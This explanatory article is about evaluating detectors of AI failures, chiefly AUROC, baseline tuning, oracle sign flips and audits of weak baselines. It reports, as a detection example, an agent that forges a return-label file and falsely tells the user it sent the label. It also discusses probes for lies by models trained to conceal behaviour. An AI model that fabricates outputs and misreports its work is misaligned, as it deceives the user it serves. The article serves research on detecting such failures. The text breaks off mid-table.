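# Baselines in papers on detecting model failures: how they are chosen, tuned and scored, and why some fall below chance

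## How detectors of model failures are scored and compared

A detector of model failures assigns a number to something an AI model has received or produced, with higher numbers meant for cases where the model has gone wrong. Researchers build detectors because models often fail without warning, and a false answer can read as fluently as a true one. Papers that propose a new detector usually compare it with several older methods, called baselines, on the same test data and report that the new one scores higher. The value of that result depends on how well the researchers chose and ran the baselines.

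### Three kinds of failure

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, gives the example of a model that was asked for the richest person who never finished high school and answered Bill Gates. The reference answer is Amancio Ortega.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a report by an agent (a model that acts through software tools) as deceptive when it materially misleads the user given what the agent had already seen and done, whatever the agent intended. In one example, a user wanted to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it, and told the user it had sent the printable label. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026)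 sets a stricter test for lying, which also requires the model to believe the opposite of what it asserts.

The third task is detecting anomalous or out-of-distribution inputs, which do not resemble the model's training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits. On average, the network assigned 91% probability to the digit it predicted.

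In all three tasks, the detector gives each item a single numerical score. The score need not be a probability, and it means little except in comparison with other items' scores.

### AUROC as a contest between pairs

Papers usually evaluate such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of failures scored above a threshold) against the false positive rate (the share of non-failures scored above it) as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a detector that assigns every item the same score also gives 0.5.

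Suppose three failures score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three non-failures score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. There are nine pairs. The failures at 0.2 and 0.3 lose all of theirs, and the failure at 0.6 beats 0.4 and 0.5 but loses to 0.7. Two pairs of nine come out right, for an AUROC of 0.22. Now multiply every score by −1. Each pair that was wrong becomes right and the reverse, so seven of nine are correct and the AUROC is 0.78. The same holds for any set of scores *s*:

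AUROC(−*s*) = 1 − AUROC(*s*)

An AUROC of 0.22 therefore carries as much information about the order of the items as one of 0.78, provided the reader knows to reverse the ranking. Sign errors are easy to make because many detectors began as measures of confidence, which tend to be higher when the model is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier gives to its top choice, and negated it when the task was to detect errors or unusual inputs. They noted that swapping the two classes and negating the score together leave AUROC unchanged. Doing only one of the two turns 0.78 into 0.22. A confound in the data or bad luck can also produce a below-chance AUROC.

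Because only the order of the scores matters, a detector can work even when its raw scores look unreasonable. The digit network's confidence in noise was 91%, but its confidence in real digits was generally higher, so the maximum softmax probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

### How far chance moves the figure

A worthless detector rarely scores exactly 0.5 on a finite test set. Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982, as *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) recounts, that AUROC equals the Mann–Whitney U statistic divided by the number of pairs. U is a standard rank statistic with a known distribution, so its standard error carries over. With *n*₁ failures, *n*₀ non-failures and no ties, *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) gives the AUROC of an uninformative classifier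 as roughly normal around 0.5, with standard error

√( (*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12 *n*₁ *n*₀) )

If a detector guesses at random, the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.058 on a test with 50 failures and 50 non-failures, so it will score between 0.38 and 0.62 in roughly 95% of such tests. With 250 of each, the standard error is 0.026 and the range is 0.45–0.55. An AUROC of 0.42 is therefore unremarkable in the smaller test but hard to attribute to chance in the larger one.

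The size of the rarer class limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. With ten failures, the standard error cannot fall below 0.091, however many non-failures there are. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, simulated random predictions at class ratios from 99:1 to 1:99. The average AUROC stayed at 0.5 at every ratio, but at the most extreme ratios the runs that scored above chance averaged about 0.75.

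The formula also assumes that both groups' scores follow the same distribution. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated two groups of 1,000 with the same centre and very different spreads. The AUROC still averaged 0.5, but its standard deviation was 0.0155, about a fifth more than the formula's 0.0129. So the usual range is somewhat too narrow when, for example, scores vary much more for failures than for correct answers.

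In a large table, some results are likely to fall well above or below 0.5 by luck alone. OpenHalDet has 16 detectors and 17 datasets, which makes 272 results for each model. If every detector in a table that size performed at chance, about a dozen results would still fall more than two standard errors from 0.5, half of them below. The formula also covers only the comparison of one detector with chance. For other questions, such as whether one detector beats another, researchers often use the bootstrap, which Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) describe in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*. This means redrawing the test items with replacement many times, recomputing the figure each time, and seeing how much it varies.

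### When ranking and thresholds disagree

Using a detector requires picking a threshold and acting on the cases that score above it. Balanced accuracy measures performance at one threshold. It is the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of non-failures below the threshold), so guessing gives 0.5 however common failures are. Plain accuracy depends on how common they are, so a detector that never flags a failure is 99% accurate when failures make up 1% of cases.

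AUROC and balanced accuracy can differ widely for the same detector. For example, suppose a detector gives three failures scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45, and three non-failures scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35. The failure scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. But with a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags nothing, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

Detectors with the same AUROC can differ in accuracy once their thresholds are set. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models they had trained to conceal a behaviour, setting most thresholds so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary, harmless responses. Two of the detectors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Both had a median AUROC of 0.75, but one had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, barely better than guessing, and the other 0.65.

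A detector with a very high AUROC can still miss most failures when few false alarms are allowed. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false claims by agents reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of neutral conversation turns, it caught 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, and the useful range here is narrow.

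Reporting AUROC is still reasonable when the question is whether a model's representations contain a signal at all. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of how models represent lies internally, uses AUROC as its main measure for this reason and leaves strict limits on false alarms to later work. A claim that a detector is ready to monitor a system also needs results at a specific threshold.

### What a baseline is for

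An AUROC of 0.75 is hard to interpret without baselines, because some test sets are easy and others nearly impossible. Comparison with a random baseline, which scores 0.5, shows only whether a detector picks up any signal. A trivial baseline uses a surface feature such as answer length or task type. If length alone reaches 0.75, a sophisticated detector with the same score may have learned only to measure length.

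A standard baseline is the method that papers in a field usually report. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for others to beat, and their own more elaborate method beat it on only some tasks. A strong baseline is the best method available under the same conditions of access, labels and budget. The two may be the same method when a field is young, but they can differ later.

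The following results show how much the choice matters. They are the average AUROCs of eight of OpenHalDet's 16 methods across its 17 datasets, all on one model, Qwen3-8B.

| Method | What it reads | Extra model output | Use of failure labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The model's stated confidence in its answer | One follow-up reply | None | 0.60 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's verdict on its own answer | One follow-up reply | None | 0.72 |
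| Perplexity | Token probabilities of the answer | None | None | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI version) | Contradictions between the answer and fresh answers | Five fresh answers | None | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meaning among fresh answers | Five fresh answers | None | 0.59 |
| CCS | Activations on contrasting pairs | None sampled | To set the sign | 0.60 |
| MIND | Activations during the answer | None | To train the classifier | 0.74 |
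| SAPLMA | Activations | None | To train the classifier | 0.76 |

A hypothetical new detector that needs no labels and scores 0.70 here would beat semantic entropy by 0.11 and perplexity by 0.05, but it would lose to self-evaluation, which requires asking the model only one more question. All three comparisons would be accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would be misled.

### Access, labels and cost

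Two methods are comparable only to the extent that they use the same resources. Li and colleagues sort detectors by access. Black-box methods use only text, grey-box methods also use token probabilities, and white-box methods use activations or other internal signals. A company that rents a model through an interface may be unable to run white-box methods. More access made little difference to average scores on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, where black-box methods averaged 0.661, grey-box methods 0.665 and white-box methods 0.659. The best individual methods, though, were mostly white-box and mostly trained on labels.

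Labels probably matter more than access. Supervised methods learn from examples labelled as failures or non-failures, which label-free methods don't use. In OpenHalDet, the supervised detectors trained on 60% of the dataset that also supplied the test items. These conditions are close to the most favourable possible, so beating a label-free baseline under them mainly shows that labels help.

The distinction between supervised and unsupervised detectors is not always clear in practice. Li and colleagues list both CCS and MIND as unsupervised, but their implementation of MIND trains on hallucination labels because the original recipe for generating substitute labels did not transfer to so many tasks. Their CCS learns its direction without labels but then uses the training labels to decide which end means "hallucination", so it is not quite label-free either. Neither implementation uses the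 test labels, so neither has an improper advantage on the test set. On Llama-3.2-3B, MIND averaged 0.75 and CCS 0.57, and some of that gap may come from how the implementations use labels rather than from the ideas behind the two methods.

Detectors also differ in running time. Methods that sample five new answers take far longer than those that reuse the original answer, and Li and colleagues found detectors with similar AUROC but very different running times.

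Cooney and colleagues compared their lie-detection probes with a judge, a separate language model that reads the transcript, including the suspect model's written reasoning. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.82, well above the probes'. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge had an advantage, because they kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the suspect model's true belief. They also set the judge's threshold by hand but calibrated the other detectors' thresholds on harmless text.

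### Three decisions and three views

Researchers who compare failure detectors decide which baselines to include, how to tune them, and which sign to give their scores. The table above shows how the choice of baselines can change a new method's margin. Tuning, the choice of a method's free settings, can matter as much. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyses 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) used in building them, far more than to the training data or the layer. Trying one prompt for the baseline and twenty for the new method therefore gives the new method an unfair advantage. For the sign, researchers can keep the native direction, which the method's original paper or official code fixed in advance, or reverse it after looking at the test labels. Reversing it this way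 is called an oracle flip, and it biases the result upward.

Researchers disagree about what most needs fixing in how detectors are compared. Some attribute much of the reported progress to weak baselines, because new methods often beat baselines that were badly tuned or out of date. Others think researchers should run baselines exactly as published, keeping even the sign of the score, because changing a baseline after seeing the results introduces its own bias. A third group thinks the test data distort results more than the baselines do; *PARALLAX* (2026) attributes much of the reported progress in hallucination detection to how the benchmarks were built.

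## The view that weak baselines account for much of the reported progress

A new method can beat a baseline because the method is good or because the baseline is weak. On this view, weak baselines explain much of the progress that papers report. If so, margins should shrink when someone repeats a comparison with a better baseline, and the best scores in a field should rise more slowly than its reported gains imply. Researchers in several branches of machine learning have tested both predictions by auditing published papers. Their audits covered fields other than failure detection, but the comparisons have the same form.

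### Reported gains that do not accumulate

If each paper in a field improves on earlier work, the best score on a fixed test should rise over the years. Researchers can check this in document retrieval, the task of ranking documents by relevance to a query, because they share test collections from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Teams send TREC their rankings for a common set of queries, and the organisers publish the scores.

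Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, compared a decade of later results with those original scores. They went through every paper from the SIGIR (1998–2008) and CIKM (2004–2008) conferences. According to a companion paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009), 108 papers reported scores on the main TREC collections. For each one, the team recorded the scores of the baseline and the new method, usually as mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents come near the top of the ranking.

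Armstrong and colleagues found no upward trend in the scores. Baselines often fell below the median of the systems originally submitted to TREC, and only a handful of new results beat the best of those systems. On one collection, the free search engine Terrier scored higher than all but four of the results published since its release. Scores did keep rising on one web-search task from 2003, so this method can detect progress when it occurs.

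Later authors often cited the audit as proof that retrieval had stopped improving. Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) argue in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that this goes too far. The audit's graphs mix results for short and long versions of the queries, and the top TREC scores commonly came from the long versions. When Kharazmi and colleagues kept only the short queries, they found that published methods had beaten the best comparable TREC score more than once on every collection, and that on two collections most methods had beaten it. This did not change the finding that many baselines were weak.

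Ten years after the first audit, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, repeated the exercise on a single collection from 2004. They searched eleven journals and conferences from 2005 to 2018 for every paper that used it, added a few from Google Scholar, and found 109 with usable scores. In 36 of them (33%), the baseline scored below the median TREC system of 2004. In 65 (60%), the best new result scored below RM3 with default settings, an established technique that adds words from the first search results to the query. Only six papers beat the best TREC system of 2004, and the highest score dated from 2009. Some of the papers had other aims, such as speed, so not every low score was a failed attempt to set a record.

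### What survives a better baseline

Flat scores are indirect evidence. The opinion piece *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (Lin, 2018) reports a direct test of two then-recent papers on ranking documents with neural networks. Lin tuned the baseline RM3, and the word-matching formula BM25 it builds on, by trying a grid of settings. The first paper reported a mean average precision of 0.2971 for its best neural model and 0.2865 for its own version of RM3. Lin's RM3 reached 0.2973, which eliminated the neural model's gain.

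Lin credits the first paper with tuning a simpler formula well, and its score for that formula matched his almost exactly. But the paper built RM3 on that formula, and BM25 was a slightly better base. The second paper compared its models only with two versions of BM25, the better of which scored 0.250. Its best neural model scored 0.272, below Lin's 0.299 for RM3, although its main experiments were on another collection.

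A method that beat a weak baseline may still improve a strong one. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding five neural models to Lin's tuned baseline. One model, DRMM, significantly raised the score, from 0.303 to 0.315. This gain was about half the 0.024 that DRMM had achieved over a baseline near the TREC median in the paper that introduced it. The other four models made no significant difference. Another team later reached the same conclusion with more models and entirely different code, according to the survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020).

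Kharazmi and colleagues measured how often gains over weak baselines carry over to strong ones. They took 71 rankings that teams had submitted to TREC in 2009–2011 and applied nine versions of techniques that make search results more varied. One version significantly improved 95% of the weak rankings and 60% of the middling ones, but only one of the ten strong ones, even though it used topic information from the TREC assessors' judgements. Several other versions made strong rankings significantly worse. Detectors usually replace a baseline instead of building on it, but researchers can run a similar test by checking whether the new score adds anything to the best existing one.

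Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, produced a more one-sided result. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 for long papers that used deep learning to produce ranked suggestions, and found 18. They contacted authors for missing code and data and waited 30 days. They could reproduce seven of the papers. They compared those seven methods, run with their original settings, with much simpler ones, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked. They tuned each simple method over 35 trials.

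The simple methods often beat six of the seven methods. One of the six was CMN, a neural method from 2018. On one dataset, CMN placed the right item in its top five 80.7% of the time, while the method based on similar users did so 82.1% of the time. On another dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody worked best, succeeding 54.3% of the time against CMN's 42.0%. The original paper had not tried this baseline. The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10–20%, but its lead over a tuned linear model from 2011 was at most about 5% and disappeared on one of the measures.

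*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the study, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. Many of the margins in the first study were small, though, so it is stronger evidence that the neural methods brought no clear gain than that they were worse.

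The largest reversals come from physics. Many researchers have trained neural networks to solve partial differential equations, which describe fluid motion among other things, faster than conventional software does. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) judged comparisons between the two by two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a conventional solver also runs faster when its user accepts a rougher answer. The second is to compare with an efficient conventional method. The first rule has a counterpart in failure detection, where a detector that samples five extra answers should be compared with baselines allowed the same amount of computation.

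McGreivy and Hakim went through the publication lists of 258 researchers and everything that cited two key articles. They found 82 papers that met their criteria, of which 76 claimed to beat a conventional solver. Sixty of the 76 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 passed, and two were doubtful. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure about a paper, they generally let it pass, so 60 may be an undercount. Papers that passed tended to report smaller gains than those that failed.

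They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional solver did better in seven. One network that had been 12 times faster than its original baseline was 35 to 500 times slower than the stronger one. Another was still faster, but its speed-up fell from about 1,000 times to seven.

A baseline can also be weak because researchers measured it badly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes a 2025 audit by Chandak and colleagues of seven papers that credited reinforcement learning with improving language models' reasoning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and the baseline in such papers is the same model before that training. The audit found that the papers gave their baselines much lower scores than earlier reports had, and that the claimed improvements did not hold up. Stoltz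 and colleagues note that the wording of a prompt, a limit on length or a fault in the code that extracts answers can shift a score. If the baseline's score is too low for such a reason, the training may seem to teach the model something it could already do.

### Baselines that are missing altogether

Some papers leave out the most informative comparison. In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed the 2017 papers from NIPS, a major machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. They screened 679 abstracts for new methods that learn from labelled examples and reached a conclusion on 121 papers. Only 11 (9%) reported an uninformed baseline, meaning a stand-in for guessing. Sixty-six (55%) compared their method with the state of the art, and three of the other 55 explained why they had not. About a third gave confidence intervals, and 3% made a formal statistical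 comparison with a baseline.

Király and colleagues conclude that without an uninformed baseline, a method and all its competitors could be worse than guessing. Leaving out that baseline matters less when readers know what guessing would score, as they do with AUROC. It matters more in cases like the recommender example, where showing everyone the most popular items won, although nobody could have known in advance how well it would do. For detectors, the nearest equivalent is a trivial baseline such as answer length, whose score also depends on the dataset.

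The 55% figure is less certain than the 9% because the reviewers often disagreed about whether a baseline counted as state of the art. They dropped two more papers because they could not settle that question. Authors face the same difficulty when they choose baselines.

The table brings the audits together.

| Audit | Papers examined | New test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 108 retrieval papers, all from two conferences | Comparison with original TREC scores | No upward trend; baselines often below the TREC median |
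| Lin | 2 hand-picked papers on neural ranking | Tuned RM3 | One gain vanished; the other paper's best model scored well below RM3 |
| Yang and colleagues | 109 retrieval papers, from a search of eleven venues | 5 neural models added to tuned RM3 | 33% of baselines below the TREC median; 1 of 5 models helped |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 18 recommender papers, all from four conference series | 7 methods against tuned simple ones | Simple methods often beat 6 of 7 (11 of 12 in the extended study) |
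| McGreivy and Hakim | 76 papers on fluid equations, from a systematic search | 10 comparisons with stronger solvers | 79% of baselines weak; 3 of 10 advantages survived |
| Chandak and colleagues, as described by Stoltz and colleagues | 7 papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning | Comparison with earlier scores for the starting models | Starting scores too low; gains did not hold up |
| Király and colleagues | 121 papers from one year of NIPS | None | 9% had an uninformed baseline, 55% a state-of-the-art one |

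### How an equal method comes to look better

These results can occur without anyone cheating. *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers usually know their own method far better than its competitors. They notice and fix odd results from their own method, but may accept a poor score from a baseline because they expected one. Lin thinks unequal tuning effort is the main reason his baselines did better than other people's. He adds that authors have little reason to tune a baseline carefully, since doing so only reduces the new method's lead.

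The recommender papers give examples of unequal effort. The CMN paper gave the best settings for its own method but did not say how the baselines were tuned. The paper on NeuMF, a well-known neural method from 2017, varied only one setting of its nearest-neighbour baseline. A third paper took the settings of two baselines from earlier publications, although it used different data. Some researchers copy old scores as well as old settings. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, cite work showing that outdated results for a competitor can make an improvement look larger than it is.

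A small calculation shows how much unequal effort can distort a comparison. Suppose a new detector and a baseline both have a true AUROC of 0.70. On a test set with about 150 failures and 150 non-failures, the measured AUROC will vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.03. The researchers try 20 variants of the new detector, with different layers, prompts or random seeds, and every variant has a true AUROC of 0.70. They report the variant that scores highest on the test set, and they run the baseline once.

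If the scatter is normal and independent, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value. The new detector will therefore score about 0.756, an apparent gain of 0.056 over an equally good baseline. With 5 variants the expected gain is 0.035, and with 100 it is 0.075. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest, and 20 of them are runs of the new detector, so it beats the baseline about 95% of the time. For *k* variants, the chance is *k*/(*k* + 1).

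In practice the runs share the same test items, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation between any two runs is 0.75, the expected gain from 20 variants halves to 0.028, but the chance that at least one variant beats the baseline is still 95%.

This gain would disappear on new test data, because the winning variant's true AUROC is still only 0.70. But unequal tuning can also produce a gain that persists on new data. Suppose that, for both methods, true AUROC varies across settings with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If the new method gets 20 trials, judged accurately on separate data, its best setting will have a true AUROC of about 0.756. The baseline, run on one arbitrary setting, will average 0.70. This gap will appear on every new test set until the baseline also gets 20 trials.

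The audits found both problems. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined the code of two recommender methods and found that the methods' developers had used the test set to decide how long to train, which is the first problem. The stronger baselines that they and Lin built mostly reveal the second. The second problem could easily arise with deception probes too, because their performance depends so heavily on the system prompt.

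Weak baselines then spread from paper to paper. Authors often compare a new method with whatever the previous paper used, partly because reviewers expect it. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found several recent papers that treated NeuMF as a state-of-the-art baseline, although simple methods beat it on one dataset and a linear model beat it on another. They also found that a method called CVAE did improve on an older one, CDL, raising the share of relevant items in its top 50 suggestions from about 5% to 8%. But a tuned nearest-neighbour method that used the same kinds of data reached 18% or more.

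Finally, suppose researchers tune two equally good detectors equally, run each once, and publish only when the new one scores higher. With the same independent scatter as before, the new detector scores higher half the time, by an average of 0.034. Journals and conferences would then contain only gains, even though every experiment was fair.

The literature on fluid equations is similar. Of the 82 papers McGreivy and Hakim found, four reported that the neural network lost. In a separate random sample, none of the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim also compared the 76 papers in which the neural network won with 60 papers on a type of network that researchers know to be slower than conventional solvers. Of the 76, 80% reported relative speed or cost in the abstract, compared with 8% of the 60. That contrast is somewhat unfair,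 because a paper had to compare speed or cost to be among the 76. Still, only seven of the 60 mentioned the comparison anywhere, which suggests that authors tend to leave out a comparison they expect to lose.

Authors want to beat the baseline, so they look for conditions in which it does poorly. Henderson and Brunskill (2018) conclude in *Distilling Information from a Flood* that pooling a baseline's scores from many papers would give something closer to a lower bound on what the baseline can do than to a fair estimate.

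### Whether the auditors picked easy targets

One objection to this view is that auditors look where they already expect trouble. Lin openly chose neural ranking because he believed that fashionable fields produce less reliable findings, and he says his two examples show only that weak baselines exist, not that they are typical.

This reply applies less to most of the other audits. Armstrong, Yang, Ferrari Dacrema, Király and their colleagues covered named venues over fixed years, and McGreivy and Hakim searched systematically for every paper that met written criteria. Within those fields, figures such as 33% and 79% do not depend on how anyone chose examples. The figures for how much of a gain survives are weaker because they rest on smaller, less representative samples. McGreivy and Hakim mostly repeated highly cited work on simple problems. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could only rerun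 methods with working code, which may have made the field look better than it is if careful authors are more likely to share their code.

Even when auditors sample systematically within a field, their choice of field can be biased. Yang and colleagues, for example, set out to test Lin's complaint. Henderson and Brunskill warn that conferences may reject a review that merely confirms what people already believe, so an audit that found sound baselines everywhere might never be published. Herrmann and colleagues list more than a dozen studies, from language modelling to reinforcement learning, in which published results later looked too optimistic. Their list shows that the problem is widespread, but the list has the same selection bias. Only Király and colleagues sampled broadly across machine learning, and they recorded whether baselines were present, not whether the gains survived better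 ones. So there is no reliable estimate of how much of the reported progress in machine learning weak baselines explain, and none that applies directly to failure detectors.

Auditors can also be unfair to the newly proposed methods. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues compared each neural method with several simple ones and asked whether any of the simple ones won, which gives the simple methods several chances. This could explain some of the neural methods' narrow defeats, but it cannot explain the clearest results. On the first dataset described above, all four tuned simple methods beat CMN at placing the right item in the top five.

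A successful audit of past results is also weak evidence about how later methods will perform. Lin withdrew his attack on neural ranking a year after making it. In *The neural hype, justified!* (Lin, 2021), written for the December 2019 issue of the same journal, he pointed to a year of rapid progress, and his references include early work that used BERT, a pretrained language model, to rank documents. His criticism of the earlier comparisons could still be correct. The weak baselines had hidden how little the older neural models added, but this was not evidence that neural ranking would fail.

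## The view that baselines should be run as published

Some researchers run each baseline with its official code, default settings and original scoring direction, and report the result even if it is below chance. They don't tune weak baselines to improve them, because tuning needs labels and a decision about when to stop.

### Labels that the user would not have

Many detectors are for settings without labelled failures. Users then have to decide in advance whether a high score indicates a failure, because they have no examples to check against.

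Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Anomaly Detection as Finite-Horizon Control*, apply this reasoning to detectors that look for unusual members of a network, such as fraudulent accounts. They compare their label-free method, EB-GAD, with nine baselines on 11 datasets. They keep every baseline's scores in their native direction, even though several baselines fall below chance on some datasets. They call flipping the scores an "oracle operation" because it requires the test labels.

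This decision helps their own method, because reversing the scores of one baseline would put that baseline ahead of EB-GAD on two related Bitcoin datasets. The argument is still sound. A user without labels who ran that baseline would have investigated legitimate transactions before illicit ones, and could not have known to reverse the scores. The same goes for any other setting that researchers choose by its test AUROC.

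### How much an oracle flip adds

Some of the gain from an oracle flip is pure noise. Suppose researchers always report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. On a test with 50 failures and 50 non-failures, where a useless detector's standard error is 0.058, every result below 0.5 becomes one equally far above it. The average distance from the centre of a normal distribution is about 0.80 standard deviations, so the average reported score becomes

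0.5 + 0.80 × 0.058 ≈ 0.55

The figure is 0.52 with 250 of each class and 0.61 with ten of each. In the test with 50 of each, the chance that a useless detector scores above 0.60 rises from about 4% to 8%.

Averaging over many datasets does not remove this bias if researchers choose the sign separately for each one. Across 17 datasets of this size, a useless detector with a fixed sign would average 0.50, with a standard error of 0.014. If researchers flipped the sign wherever that raised the score, the detector would average 0.55, more than three of those standard errors above chance. Choosing one sign for all 17 datasets would raise the average only to 0.51.

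The noise matters much less for detectors with a real signal. If the true AUROC is 0.70, a test with 50 examples of each class will almost never give a result below 0.5 that could be flipped. When a flip turns 0.22 into 0.78 on a test of reasonable size, luck explains little of the 0.78. The only objection then is that a user without labels would not have known to reverse the score.

Researchers can make an oracle flip by accident. By default, pROC, an R package for drawing ROC curves, compares the medians of the two groups and sets the score's direction to match. pROC's *Frequently asked questions* explains that this gives an average AUROC above 0.5 even on randomised data. According to the manual on RDocumentation, users should set the direction themselves whenever they resample or randomise. Anyone who leaves the default on will rarely see a below-chance score.

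### Where tuning stops

Tuning has no natural stopping point, and it takes a lot of computation. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 detectors on 47 datasets with five random seeds, which took 10,575 runs. Trying 20 settings for each detector would have taken 211,500. One of EB-GAD's baselines needed almost 11 hours on a data-centre processor for a single dataset, so trying 20 settings would have taken about nine days.

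Researchers who cannot try every setting must choose which ones to skip, and they are usually developing a rival method. Default settings at least come from people who wanted the baseline to do well. Many users will also run the defaults, and a heavily re-tuned baseline is arguably no longer the published method.

Experiments on how well default settings work have given mixed results. *UniOD* (2025) compares anomaly detectors at their default settings with the same detectors tuned on other datasets. Tuning helped five methods that the paper names, but some others did slightly worse. The paper's explanation is that developers choose defaults to work in most situations, while the best settings for one dataset may not suit another.

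*Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) reports much larger gains from tuning. Its system chooses settings for a new dataset without labels, using records of how well many settings performed on older benchmark datasets. It improved on the defaults of two standard detectors, LOF and Isolation Forest, by 58% and 66% on average. This considerably weakens the case for defaults, since a baseline can be improved without labels from the test dataset.

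Some methods are also so sensitive to their settings that any single choice could perform well or badly. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites earlier findings that LOF's performance can vary tenfold with the number of neighbours it uses, and that of RAE, a neural detector, 37-fold across its settings.

*Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) conjectures that a method's recommended default values closely reflect the datasets on which its developers first tested it. If this is right, a baseline run as published has an advantage on those datasets and a disadvantage on others. Researchers could then weaken a baseline by testing it on new data, without changing its settings.

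"As published" can also mean several things, so researchers who want to leave baselines alone still have to make choices. For older methods, the same comparison took default values from the original authors, a survey or a software package. *Anomaly Detection with Score Distribution Discrimination* (2023) used its own implementation of one baseline because it found no public code, and replaced a layer of another so that the baseline would accept tables of data.

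### Permission to lose

Another argument for this view is that reviewers will reject some good ideas early if they accept only papers that beat every existing method. A new idea often performs worse at first than an old one that people have refined for years.

Reviewing guidelines support this. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for major language-processing conferences, tells reviewers that state-of-the-art results are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a scientific contribution. A method might instead contribute by being more efficient, fairer or easier to interpret. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, says in its 2026 guide that falling short of the state of the art is not in itself a reason to reject a paper. ACL-IJCNLP 2021's *Reviewing Advice* says that reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the best known results.

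None of this excuses a badly run baseline. ACL Rolling Review's exemption is for authors who do not claim state-of-the-art results, and researchers presenting new detectors often do claim them. The same guidelines list baselines "not sufficiently well-tuned for a fair comparison" as a fault and explicitly include prompt tuning.

ICLR's guide also reproduces a negative review as a model of good reviewing. The paper compared its method with DQN, an algorithm for learning to play games. DQN did better than the method on the Atari game Pong but worse on small control problems. The reviewer suspected that the authors had not tuned DQN for the small problems, whereas its default design was already well tuned for Atari. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* describes the same weakness of default settings.

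The guidelines let authors publish a method that performs worse than a strong baseline, but that doesn't justify leaving the baseline out or running it poorly. Greater tolerance for methods that underperform should improve baselines, because authors who can still publish have less reason to avoid a strong comparison.

### What twenty labels can settle

The objection to oracle flips is that they use test labels to set the sign of a baseline's score. Researchers can often label a few items outside the test set and use those instead, since choosing between two signs does not take much data.

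The table compares the two procedures for a test with 50 failures and 50 non-failures. In one, researchers choose the sign that looks better on the test itself. In the other, they choose it using ten separate failures and ten separate non-failures, then keep it for the test. The figures are approximate and come from Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUROC above chance.

| True AUROC with the right sign | Average score, sign chosen on the test | Average score, sign chosen on 20 other items | Chance that the 20 items give the wrong sign |
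|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | No right sign |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 22% |
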